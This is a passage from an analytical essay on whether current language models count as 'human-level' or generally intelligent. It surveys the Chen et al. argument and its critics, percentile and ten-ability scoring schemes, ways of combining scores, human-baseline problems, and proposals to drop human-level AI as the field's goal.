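While Jones and Bergen were running these tests, four other researchers at the same university were discussing whether AI had reached human-level intelligence. (One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the tests.) Their article appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. From the account that Erika Johnson wrote for the University of California and the passages quoted by Daily Nous, the argument goes roughly like this:

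1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in them. It has no exact threshold.
3. No human is perfect or can do everything, so general intelligence doesn't require either.
4. We should judge machines by the evidence we accept for people, which is their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving.
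5. By that evidence, the best language models do at least as well as many people.
6. So "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Chen and colleagues arranged the evidence for general intelligence in three tiers. The first requires literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The second requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They thought language models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

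In Step 3, Chen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same variation in human abilities that leaves "human-level" undefined. If a cook who can't do long division and a mathematician who can't cook both have general intelligence, then general intelligence requires neither long division nor cooking. Enough examples like these can remove almost any ability from the requirements.

Both conclusions can be true. The variation shows that no single ability is essential for a machine, but it doesn't show which combination of abilities is enough. A pocket calculator can't cook either, and Chen and colleagues agree that it lacks general intelligence. They rely on clear cases instead of a definition, much as McCarthy did with Everest. This approach works for calculators and people, but language models are harder to classify, as the replies to the article show.

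### Do the same tests show the same thing?

In *AI and the human mind*, an April letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejected step 4. He denied that people and language models are comparable "black boxes" that we can judge by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so when people behave intelligently, we have no better explanation than that they are intelligent. But engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this principle explains what the models do. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, he adds that a system can be complex without being mysterious.

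Vannacci is right that we know more about how models came to exist than about how minds did. But knowing that engineers trained a model to predict tokens doesn't explain how it solves an unfamiliar geometry problem, just as knowing that evolution favours people who leave descendants doesn't explain how anyone does geometry. He would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. By the same rule, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. He could reply that the rule applies only to machines because our idea of intelligence comes from people, but that assumes the difference he needs to prove.

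The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more persuasive version of the objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. When we infer from somebody's answers that they are intelligent, we also rely on knowing that a human produced the answers without looking them up. A table listing a good answer to every possible question would do equally well without being intelligent. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to recognise an apple, but not if you know people have been making convincing fakes.

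Passing a law exam is equally good evidence of legal knowledge in a person and a machine, but only for the person is it also evidence of other abilities, such as finding a toy in a box. This difference matters even to someone who, like McCarthy, cares only about what a machine can do.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with high test scores, which companies can train for. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

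Their history is oversimplified, since Gubrud's original 1997 definition concerned the brain's complexity and speed. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They dismissed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as mostly recombinations of existing techniques, but AI systems have since proved far harder theorems. The news study is a better objection, because a person who relies on a machine needs it to recognise when it can't answer reliably.

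Chen and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to these critics, but they had anticipated some of the objections in their article. For example, they answered the complaint that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases. That shows such errors are compatible with intelligence, but a buyer would still want to know how often models and people make them.

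### Excuses borrowed from different people

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". But they reject the requirement that a machine be able to move and act physically, calling it an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, writing at Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because the definition itself is anthropocentric. If what humans can do determines which tasks count, tasks that involve the body seem to count too.

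The article's main example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated through text and synthesised speech for much of his life. His paralysis didn't make him less intelligent, so general intelligence doesn't require movement. David Duffy, another reader, extends the argument to memory. He compares language models that can't recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia, and notes that these people can still be generally intelligent.

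It is fair to excuse a machine from movement by comparing it with Hawking, or from memory by comparing it with H.M., who forgot each day's events. But Hawking had an excellent memory, and H.M. could walk and draw, so using both excuses together does not show that the machine matches either of them. Even if a machine could lack any one human ability and still meet the target, it wouldn't follow that it could lack all of them.

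Their answer about learning has a similar problem. Critics point out that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two are equal at chess, but if both took up Go, we would expect the faster learner to improve more quickly, and an employer who wanted someone to learn a new job would prefer that person. The reply works only if "human-level" refers to what a person can do now and leaves out what they could learn.

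One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objected that the paper under discussion sets a low standard for AI when convenient. The paper doesn't require AI to master every field, because no human has, but the contributor replied that no human has AI's memory, data or electricity supply either. The contributor suggested comparing a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. That condition would be sensible for measuring efficiency, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to know what AI can do, however much energy and space it uses.

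### What the argument supports

Chen and colleagues reject the reading of "human-level" that requires a machine to match everyone at everything. They are right that no human would pass, but the reading is still legitimate. Another contributor at Leiter Reports remarked that someone could reasonably set the standard at peak human intelligence, and a company that wants to replace its best engineers may need that standard.

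At least for tasks that people do in text, their evidence easily supports the patchwork reading, under which a machine need only match some person at each competence. A model can match an olympiad medallist at mathematics, a doctoral student at chemistry and an ordinary adult at conversation. This far exceeds the required standard, since many of the people it matches are experts.

The phrase "individual humans" in their conclusion suggests a stronger claim, that the machine equals at least one person at everything. If the list contains only questions that someone could answer in writing within an hour, the best models probably equal or beat a great many adults on all of them. If it also includes washing up and learning a trade over several months, a language model could equal only a person who can do neither, and although such people exist, few readers would guess that the headline referred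 to them.

The article is most convincing when it argues that AI is general, but generality doesn't settle whether AI is "human-level", the term in its title. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that the article also switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defends the view that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments and can't be reduced to a linear scale. AI would then be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. On this view, we could agree that a model is generally intelligent and still be unable to say whether it is more or less intelligent than a particular adult.

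*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) also starts from human limitations, but argues that if human expertise is mostly brittle and confined to particular fields, then an "archipelago of experts", made of millions of specialised modules, should also count as generally intelligent. This opposes the view of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) that intelligence means doing more with less, and that collecting "diverse calculators" would not be real progress. The chess master who struggled with shuffled boards is some evidence that expertise is narrow, but that master could still learn the violin, which a fixed collection of modules could not do.

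Even within one field, it matters which person a machine resembles. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs Leiter Reports, says law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to the models' training on written opinions, in which judges give their legal reasons but often leave out the political or practical considerations that swayed them. Other contributors expect better training to fix this. Until it does, such a model could match a good student on every part of a law exam and still predict court decisions poorly.

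## Scoring separate abilities against groups of people

Chen and colleagues could excuse each of a language model's gaps by pointing to a different person with the same gap. That is harder when researchers say in advance which abilities count and which group of people sets the standard. Researchers have used skilled adults, well-educated adults and the world's whole population as the standard, and the same machine can look much better against one group than against another.

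### Percentiles of skilled adults

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, criticized this description for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". The paper proposed grading performance by percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the people in the comparison.

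| Level | Performance at a task | A system they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, which corrects spelling and grammar |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
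| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

From level 2 up, the comparison includes only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

But the comparison group changes with the task. A "Competent AGI" must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, which might include speaking Polish, preparing tax returns and playing bridge. As with Nilsson's employment test, hardly anyone could do this for most tasks on a long list, so the standard is closer to the combined abilities of a workforce than to those of one person.

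It also isn't clear who counts as skilled. Suppose a chess program beats 90% of adults who know the rules but only 30% of those who belong to a chess club. It is Expert compared with the larger group but below Competent compared with the smaller one. Morris and colleagues ran into this problem when they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw well, which most people can't.

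"Levels of AGI" rates breadth separately, as either "narrow" or "general". A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The paper doesn't specify which tasks or how many. It suggests that the share a system must pass will be very high but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. It also says testers should be able to keep adding tasks. The paper leaves open whether people may use tools during the comparison. For example, it suggests that a self-driving car's safety might be better judged against a driver who has modern safety aids than against one who has none.

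In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI". These models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. That rating is now out of date. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reported in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that by October 2025 the best language models were scoring well enough for gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scheme has changed little, though Morris and colleagues renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", in a September 2025 revision.

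### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of abilities that the earlier scheme lacked. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus, one of its 33 authors, later co-wrote a reply to Chen and colleagues.

They took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of mental test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. IQ test makers commonly use it to decide what to include.

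Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A total of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding a rule, planning, working out what someone else knows | 0 | 7 |
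| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Following speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and calculating quickly | 3 | 3 |
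| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two models on the project's website, so the 57% describes a model from August 2025, not the much stronger ones of late 2026. Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but how much each ability counts depends on how we divide up the mind. Memory takes up three of the ten rows. If we merged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight rows equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65%.

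The weights within each ability are just as debatable. Planning and recognising letters are each worth one point, though few employers would value them equally. The sample question for planning asks for a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend, while the one for recognising letters asks which letter is missing from "do_r".

A score for one ability can also depend on another. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they got a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. The models had trouble seeing the puzzles, so their low scores on the pictures are weak evidence of how well they reason. Anyone testing reasoning has to decide whether a description is a fair substitute, and whether people should get one too.

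The phrase "well-educated adult" is also vague. The sample questions cover the American civil rights movement, the Guardian Council in Iran and the shape of a molecule of sulfur tetrafluoride. An excellent doctor in Peru might miss all three. Calculus is worth two points, and many graduates have forgotten it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, not everything such people know collectively. Few people are typical in every respect, so many well-educated adults would probably still score below 100%.

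They also left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the "quality of its actuators or sensors". A system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to take a toy out of a box.

### Nine abilities at 100% and one at zero

Imagine a well-educated man whose memory is like H.M.'s. He scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and, to keep the sum simple, 0% on long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean:

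(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Because one of the man's scores is zero, his geometric mean is also zero, even though his arithmetic mean is 90% of the standard.

GPT-5 also scored zero on long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott describe this as "a kind of amnesia", because the model started afresh with every session. They remark that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", which is a reason not to average the scores. A model with only half the required long-term memory storage could still meet their 95% threshold if it was perfect at everything else.

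Which rule is better depends on the purpose. A traveller who wants a menu translated doesn't need a translator who remembers the previous day, so the average is a reasonable guide. An office manager who forgot every conversation overnight couldn't do the job, however good their other nine abilities were.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, put the two rules into one formula. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, let

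Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Mₚ is the arithmetic mean when p is 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. As p falls further, Mₚ approaches the lowest score. Fourati's own measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
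| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues do now.)

One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero too. It is 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which keeps a single zero from cancelling all the other scores. Replacing zeros with a thousandth instead would nearly double the result, to about 31%, though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish a thousandth of human ability from a millionth.

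Fourati defends the 24% partly by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to equal the percentage of human ability achieved. He could have produced almost any figure from 0% to 58% by averaging over a different range of p.

He also argues that human abilities support one another and tend to be high or low together. That is true, but like Spearman's correlations, it may not hold for machines.

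Anyone who reports a single figure has to choose how to combine scores at least twice, because each ability's score also combines several skills. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average that includes a zero for adapting to an unstated rule. Fourati gets 19% from the same results with a weighted geometric mean.

### A profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris and Legg, proposes scoring AI systems on ten separate abilities, with no overall total. Testers would give the same tasks, instructions and tools to an AI system and a large sample of people, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. Sloman would probably have approved, since he preferred structured descriptions to single scores.

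The sample should represent adults who have finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because people gain much of the knowledge they use in everyday life only in adulthood and with schooling. This standard is lower than "well-educated", but it still excludes many of the world's adults.

Burnell and colleagues list ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues also list ten, but they don't score attention, metacognition or social cognition separately. They include speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. The OECD, an organisation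 of mostly wealthy countries, compares AI with human skills in nine domains, including manipulation and robotic intelligence. Its list would show a household robot's strengths and weaknesses much more clearly than the other two.

Profiles are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten abilities as able to match "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each ability separately, but the people it beats at reasoning needn't be the people it beats at social cognition. If the ten abilities were unrelated, a system just above the median on each would equal or beat only one person in 1,024 on all of them (½¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be one in 11, or about 9%. To find how many people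 a system matches on every ability, researchers have to count them directly.

A profile still needs a combining rule, because testers have to turn results from many tasks into one score for each ability. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of imaginary systems. They judged existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academics to write new ones.

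### A scale for everyone alive

Romero and colleagues used the world's population as their reference group. They wanted each level of an ability to reflect how rare that level is among humans, so that testers could compare a machine's reasoning with its knowledge. METR puts very different programming tasks on one scale by timing how long people take to do them, and Romero and colleagues hoped to do something similar for 18 kinds of mental demand.

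They began with written questions that people had already answered in large numbers.

| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Schoolchildren of about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | Mostly students and other young adults, many of them American | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 middle-aged and older British adults | 13 |
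| ReliabilityBench | 189 people in the US and UK | 401 |

One of the PISA questions gives a formula for men's walking, n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a step in metres. Bernard's steps are 0.80 metres long, and students have to work out his speed. He takes 112 steps a minute (140 × 0.80), so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the students got this right. The question would go through the following steps:

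1. A language model rates how much the question demands of each of the 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more, using published descriptions of each level. Bernard's walk would presumably rate higher for quantitative reasoning than for social cognition.
2. A language model reads the question, the 19% result and a description of the students. It then estimates what percentage of everyone alive would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and language.
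3. Romero and colleagues convert that percentage into a difficulty, L = −log_B(p), where p is the estimated proportion of the world's population that would succeed.
4. They compare the difficulties with the ratings from step 1, to see how much rarer success becomes with each level of an ability.

Suppose the estimate for Bernard's walk is 2%, so p = 0.02. The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. If B is 10, a question at level 1 is one that a tenth of humanity can answer and a question at level 2 is one that a hundredth can. Bernard's walk comes out at about 1.7. If B is 4, it comes out at about 2.8. A difficulty of 2.8 therefore means nothing until we know the base. (In places, Romero and colleagues use a version of the formula that adds half a level to every difficulty.)

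The original rating scales all assumed a base of 10. Romero and colleagues found that the best base ranged from about 32 for the length of a task to 1.6 for comprehension, with attention at about 17 and knowledge at 5.1. If a question's rating rises by three levels, success becomes about 130 times rarer when the question mainly requires knowledge (5.1³), but only about four times rarer when it mainly requires comprehension (1.6³). For a model that reaches level 4 in both, the knowledge result is therefore much more unusual than the comprehension result.

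Some of these bases are weak. For social cognition, the questions that the language model rated as harder turned out to be easier on average, probably because there were so few questions at the higher levels.

Once the scales were comparable, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in its other abilities. This fits GPT-5's profile, which shows 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for storing new memories. The gap isn't surprising, given how much text the models learn from, but it is a good reason not to infer much about a model's other abilities from its quiz results.

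### Asking a language model about people nobody tested

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so we can't check the estimates in step 2 directly. Romero and colleagues tested five language models on an easier problem. They told each model how one subgroup, such as women or pupils from one country, had done on a question, and asked it to predict the result for everyone who took the test.

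| Test | Average error of the five models, in percentage points | Average error if the subgroup's result is left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3–4 | 6.8 |
| PISA | 9–11 | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12–16 | 12.9 |

The models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five had larger errors than someone who assumed that the whole group did as well as the subgroup. The models were also worse at distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, as their predictions had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results.

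On TIMSS, the correlation was about 0.59 for one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia. It was about 0.02 for another, which included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the predictions there were almost useless for telling which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method gets predictably worse as a country's culture and curriculum become less familiar to the model. Knowing this is useful, but the pattern is a problem here because the estimates matter most for people whom the tests didn't reach, and they are probably least accurate for many of those people.

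The real task is also harder than the practice one, in which the model predicts the results of a group of school-age pupils from those of a subgroup. To extrapolate from 15-year-olds to the whole world, the model has to estimate, for example, how a retired farmer in Ethiopia would do on a question about walking speed. Many of the questions and results are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of them.

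The five models' estimates of how the world would do on TIMSS questions varied widely. DeepSeek's estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 percentage points on average, and the other four models' estimates by 43 to 45. A big difference could be right, because the world may do much worse than schoolchildren who have just studied the subject. But if 60% of the pupils answer a question correctly, lowering that by 9 points gives 51% for the world, and lowering it by 44 gives 16%. These can't both be right, and we can't tell which is closer without testing people.

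Small errors in the estimated success rate change the difficulty score most for the hardest questions. If a model estimates that 2% of people would succeed and the true figure is 5%, the difficulty should be 1.3 instead of 1.7 (with a base of 10). If the true figure is 0.2%, it should be 2.7. Both errors are within three percentage points, which would count as a good result in the table above. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where we would look for abilities beyond those of most people.

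Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to reduce the errors, and point out that testing an unbiased sample of the world would cost far more. A cheaper compromise would be to give a few dozen of the questions to people in the countries where the predictions failed, which would show how far off the estimates are there.

### Counting babies

A scale based on everyone alive has to include people who can't answer any of the questions. In their ethics statement, Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and say this may make "human-level" a standard that is "easier to meet by AI than educated, healthy samples".

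Suppose 60 out of 100 healthy adults can answer a question. The typical member of this group can answer it, so a machine that can't is below the typical human. If we add 40 people who can't answer, all of them babies or people with advanced dementia, the success rate falls from 60% to about 43%. The typical member of the larger group can't answer the question, so the same machine now matches the typical human, even though it hasn't learned anything.

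Romero and colleagues reply that they use the world's population only to fix the scale. They compare the scale to the metre, which scientists first defined by the size of the Earth and now use to measure anything. Once the scale exists, researchers can place any group on it, such as educated 15-year-olds, and compare a machine with that group.

This works well for measurement, but it doesn't set a pass mark. If a machine can answer questions that one person in 50 can answer, someone still has to decide whether "human-level" means one in two, one in 50 or one in a million. If they choose one in two, the threshold again depends on whether babies are counted.

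The choice of population also affects what counts as difficult. Romero and colleagues note that large countries such as India and China dominate a world average. Suppose only Iceland's roughly 400,000 people can answer a question about daily life there. That is about one person in 20,000 worldwide, which gives a difficulty of 4.3 with a base of 10, near the top of the scale, even if every Icelandic adult finds the question trivial.

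### How good the human baselines are

All of these schemes need good data on how people perform, and researchers often don't have it. In 2025 Kevin Wei, who also worked on the world-population scale, and colleagues reviewed a large sample of the human baselines used to judge AI models. According to Romero and colleagues, such reviews have found that samples were small or recruited for convenience, that people and models answered different sets of questions, and that studies didn't report how uncertain their results were. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, summarises Wei and colleagues as concluding that comparisons between people and models are "routinely under-specified".

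More recently, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced tests in which a person or a model answers questions about a picture. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper gave a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much these details matter by giving 153 people questions from ten of the tests. Sometimes a picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, long enough to get the gist but usually too short for the eyes to move, and sometimes people could look for as long as they liked. They saw the question either before the picture or only after it.

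When each question had two possible answers, people were right 67% of the time after a glimpse with no advance question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and took their time. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition and six beat people in the second. Seven models were therefore "better than humans" only when compared with people who had just a glimpse, and papers almost never mention the conditions under which people were tested.

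They recommend showing people the question first and letting them look at it for as long as they like, since this is closest to how a model takes the test. They also want researchers to report how many people answered each question and how much they agreed. Similarly, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's abilities in chemistry and biology, requires developers who follow it to state how many people were in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

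Even careful researchers can get very different human baselines for the same test. In the study that introduced V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, people were right about 99% of the time. Kang and colleagues found that people were right 61% of the time in the best of four conditions, when guessing would have given 50%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Kang and colleagues used only 96 of the questions and cut each to two possible answers. Their participants also couldn't zoom in on the pictures, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that scored 80% would be far below people by the first baseline and far above them by the second.

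## Whether "human-level" should remain a goal

Better human baselines would fix some of these problems, but some researchers think the field should stop using human ability as its main goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They write mostly about AGI, but they say similar disagreements surround "human-level AI", and most of their argument applies to both terms.

### Six traps

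Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. One trap is the illusion of consensus that a shared term can create.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that a vague goal risks "supercharging bad science" because it makes claims hard to refute. Suppose a team announces that its new system is a step towards human-level AI and tests it on 20 benchmarks. If the system improves on six of them, the team can report those six as evidence, whichever six they are. A vague goal thus makes it easy to present exploratory research, which looks for interesting patterns, as confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance.

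"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the choice of a goal as purely technical when it also involves ethics or politics. The concept of intelligence, like that of health, includes judgements about what is desirable. Even giving ten abilities ten points each, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, implies that speed matters as much as mathematics.

In a "goal lottery", a goal becomes popular because of money or luck rather than merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's job-based definition and the pursuit of top benchmark scores as examples. They also mention the decades when most of the field neglected neural networks while companies invested heavily in expert systems such as MYCIN. That example is better evidence against relying on one method than against having one goal, since researchers using either method could have been aiming at human-level AI.

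"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the extra work programmers face later when they take shortcuts now. Researchers who promise a general system can put off deciding what it is for. This also makes the system hard to test, because a system meant for any task in any environment has no normal operating conditions. Engineers can check a bridge, by contrast, against the heaviest lorries they expect to cross it.

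The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is about who chooses the goals. Even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power of the big AI companies, so the companies have most of the influence. People also announce that AI will replace experts in some field without asking those experts what their work involves.

A precise definition of AGI would help with some of these problems, such as untestable claims. It wouldn't help with exclusion, because a company can write a precise definition without consulting anyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions may avoid some of the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with an attempt. But they think the words "intelligence" and "generality" encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. Their view gained support in September 2026, when Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived. At least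 two detailed definitions were available by then, but neither man cited them.

### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals by many methods, and give more people, including users and experts from other fields, a say in choosing the goals. For example, researchers could divide computing power more evenly among projects instead of using most of it for AGI.

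They suggest that if the field still wants one overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". This is a better reason to do research than matching humans, but it is even less specific, since a hearing aid, a chess program and a cure for malaria would all count. They point out that good methods exist for checking whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods work for a particular product, such as the hearing aid, but they don't tell a researcher which abilities machines still lack.

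Their proposal would give the field many goals, which still leaves room for a few groups to try to build very broad systems, as long as nobody treats that goal as everyone's.

### Partners instead of copies

According to Dietrich and colleagues, Blay Whitby argued in 2003 that human-level AI is a mistaken goal. They agree and remark that "humans are not in short supply".

They consider four reasons for building human-level AI: to have equals in the universe, to meet a challenge, to learn how minds work, and to get unpleasant or expensive work done. They find all four morally unacceptable if the machine has a psychology like ours, because it could suffer and would probably fear death. Building one for the challenge would be like having a baby out of boredom, and building one to do unpleasant work would be making a slave. They also reject the scientific reason because researchers would have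 to understand the mind before they could copy it.

These moral objections apply to human-like AI more than to human-level AI. A machine doesn't need to feel fear to pack boxes as well as a person does. Dietrich and colleagues could reply that some abilities, such as caring for a child, may require feelings. If so, that is a reason to leave those abilities out of the target, which is possible only if the target lists its competences.

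Their own goal is for AI to improve what a person and a machine can do together, because people rarely think unaided and instead use shopping lists, phones and colleagues. This requires a variety of systems that work well in teams, can detect when they need help, and understand people well enough to request it from the right person. They also cite the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who argued in 2022 that AI should exceed human intelligence in specific areas rather than duplicate it.

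An invented example shows how different this goal is. A radiologist looks at 100 scans, each showing a tumour, and finds 90 of the tumours. The hospital can buy one of two machines to work alongside her.

| | Tumours the machine finds alone | Of the 10 she missed | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 92 | 3 | 93 |
| Machine B | 60 | 9 | 99 |

Machine A does slightly better than the radiologist at finding tumours, and machine B does much worse. But if the hospital follows up every tumour that either the radiologist or the machine finds, and if we ignore false alarms, B is the better purchase because it finds more of the tumours the radiologist misses. A researcher aiming at human level would have discarded B because it does worse than the radiologist on its own.

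Human variety is a problem for this goal too. Machine B is valuable because it finds what this radiologist misses, but it might be useless to a colleague who makes different mistakes. A claim that a machine "complements people" therefore also has to specify which people.

### The work that narrower goals leave to people

McCarthy would probably have objected to making teamwork the goal of the whole field. In the abstract of his 1998 lecture, he wrote that definitions of AI that leave part of the work to people are a mistake, and that taking them seriously held back progress, "especially by students".

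He didn't explain the remark about students, but he might worry about a case like this. Suppose a student learns that AI means building tools for doctors. She could spend years adding information about more bacteria to MYCIN, and the combined score of doctor and program would keep rising even if she never asked what the doctor contributes, such as knowing that a patient can die.

Whether leaving work to people is a mistake depends on the purpose. A hospital that already employs doctors may not need a program that can work without them, and many patients would want a doctor involved anyway. McCarthy was talking about research, where nobody learns to automate the parts left to people. The hospital can measure how much work the program leaves to people by testing it without a radiologist.

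A broad goal can also reveal missing abilities that a list of current tasks leaves out. Suppose a company wants its language model to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code. The model could do all four perfectly and still forget every conversation overnight. The company's tests wouldn't reveal this, but anyone who compared the model with a human colleague would notice within a day. This use of "human-level" doesn't require a precise point at which AI reaches that level, so McCarthy's defence of approximate concepts works well here.

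### Does the search need people?

The goal of making a system broader, without any mention of humans, doesn't specify which kinds of task are missing. A researcher could meet it by adding a thousand new tasks that all involve reading and writing text.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed a rule that does. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote him, we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create benchmarks "that are easy for humans, yet impossible for AI". Researchers can use this rule to look for something that people find easy and the best machine can't do, work on it until a machine can, and then look again.

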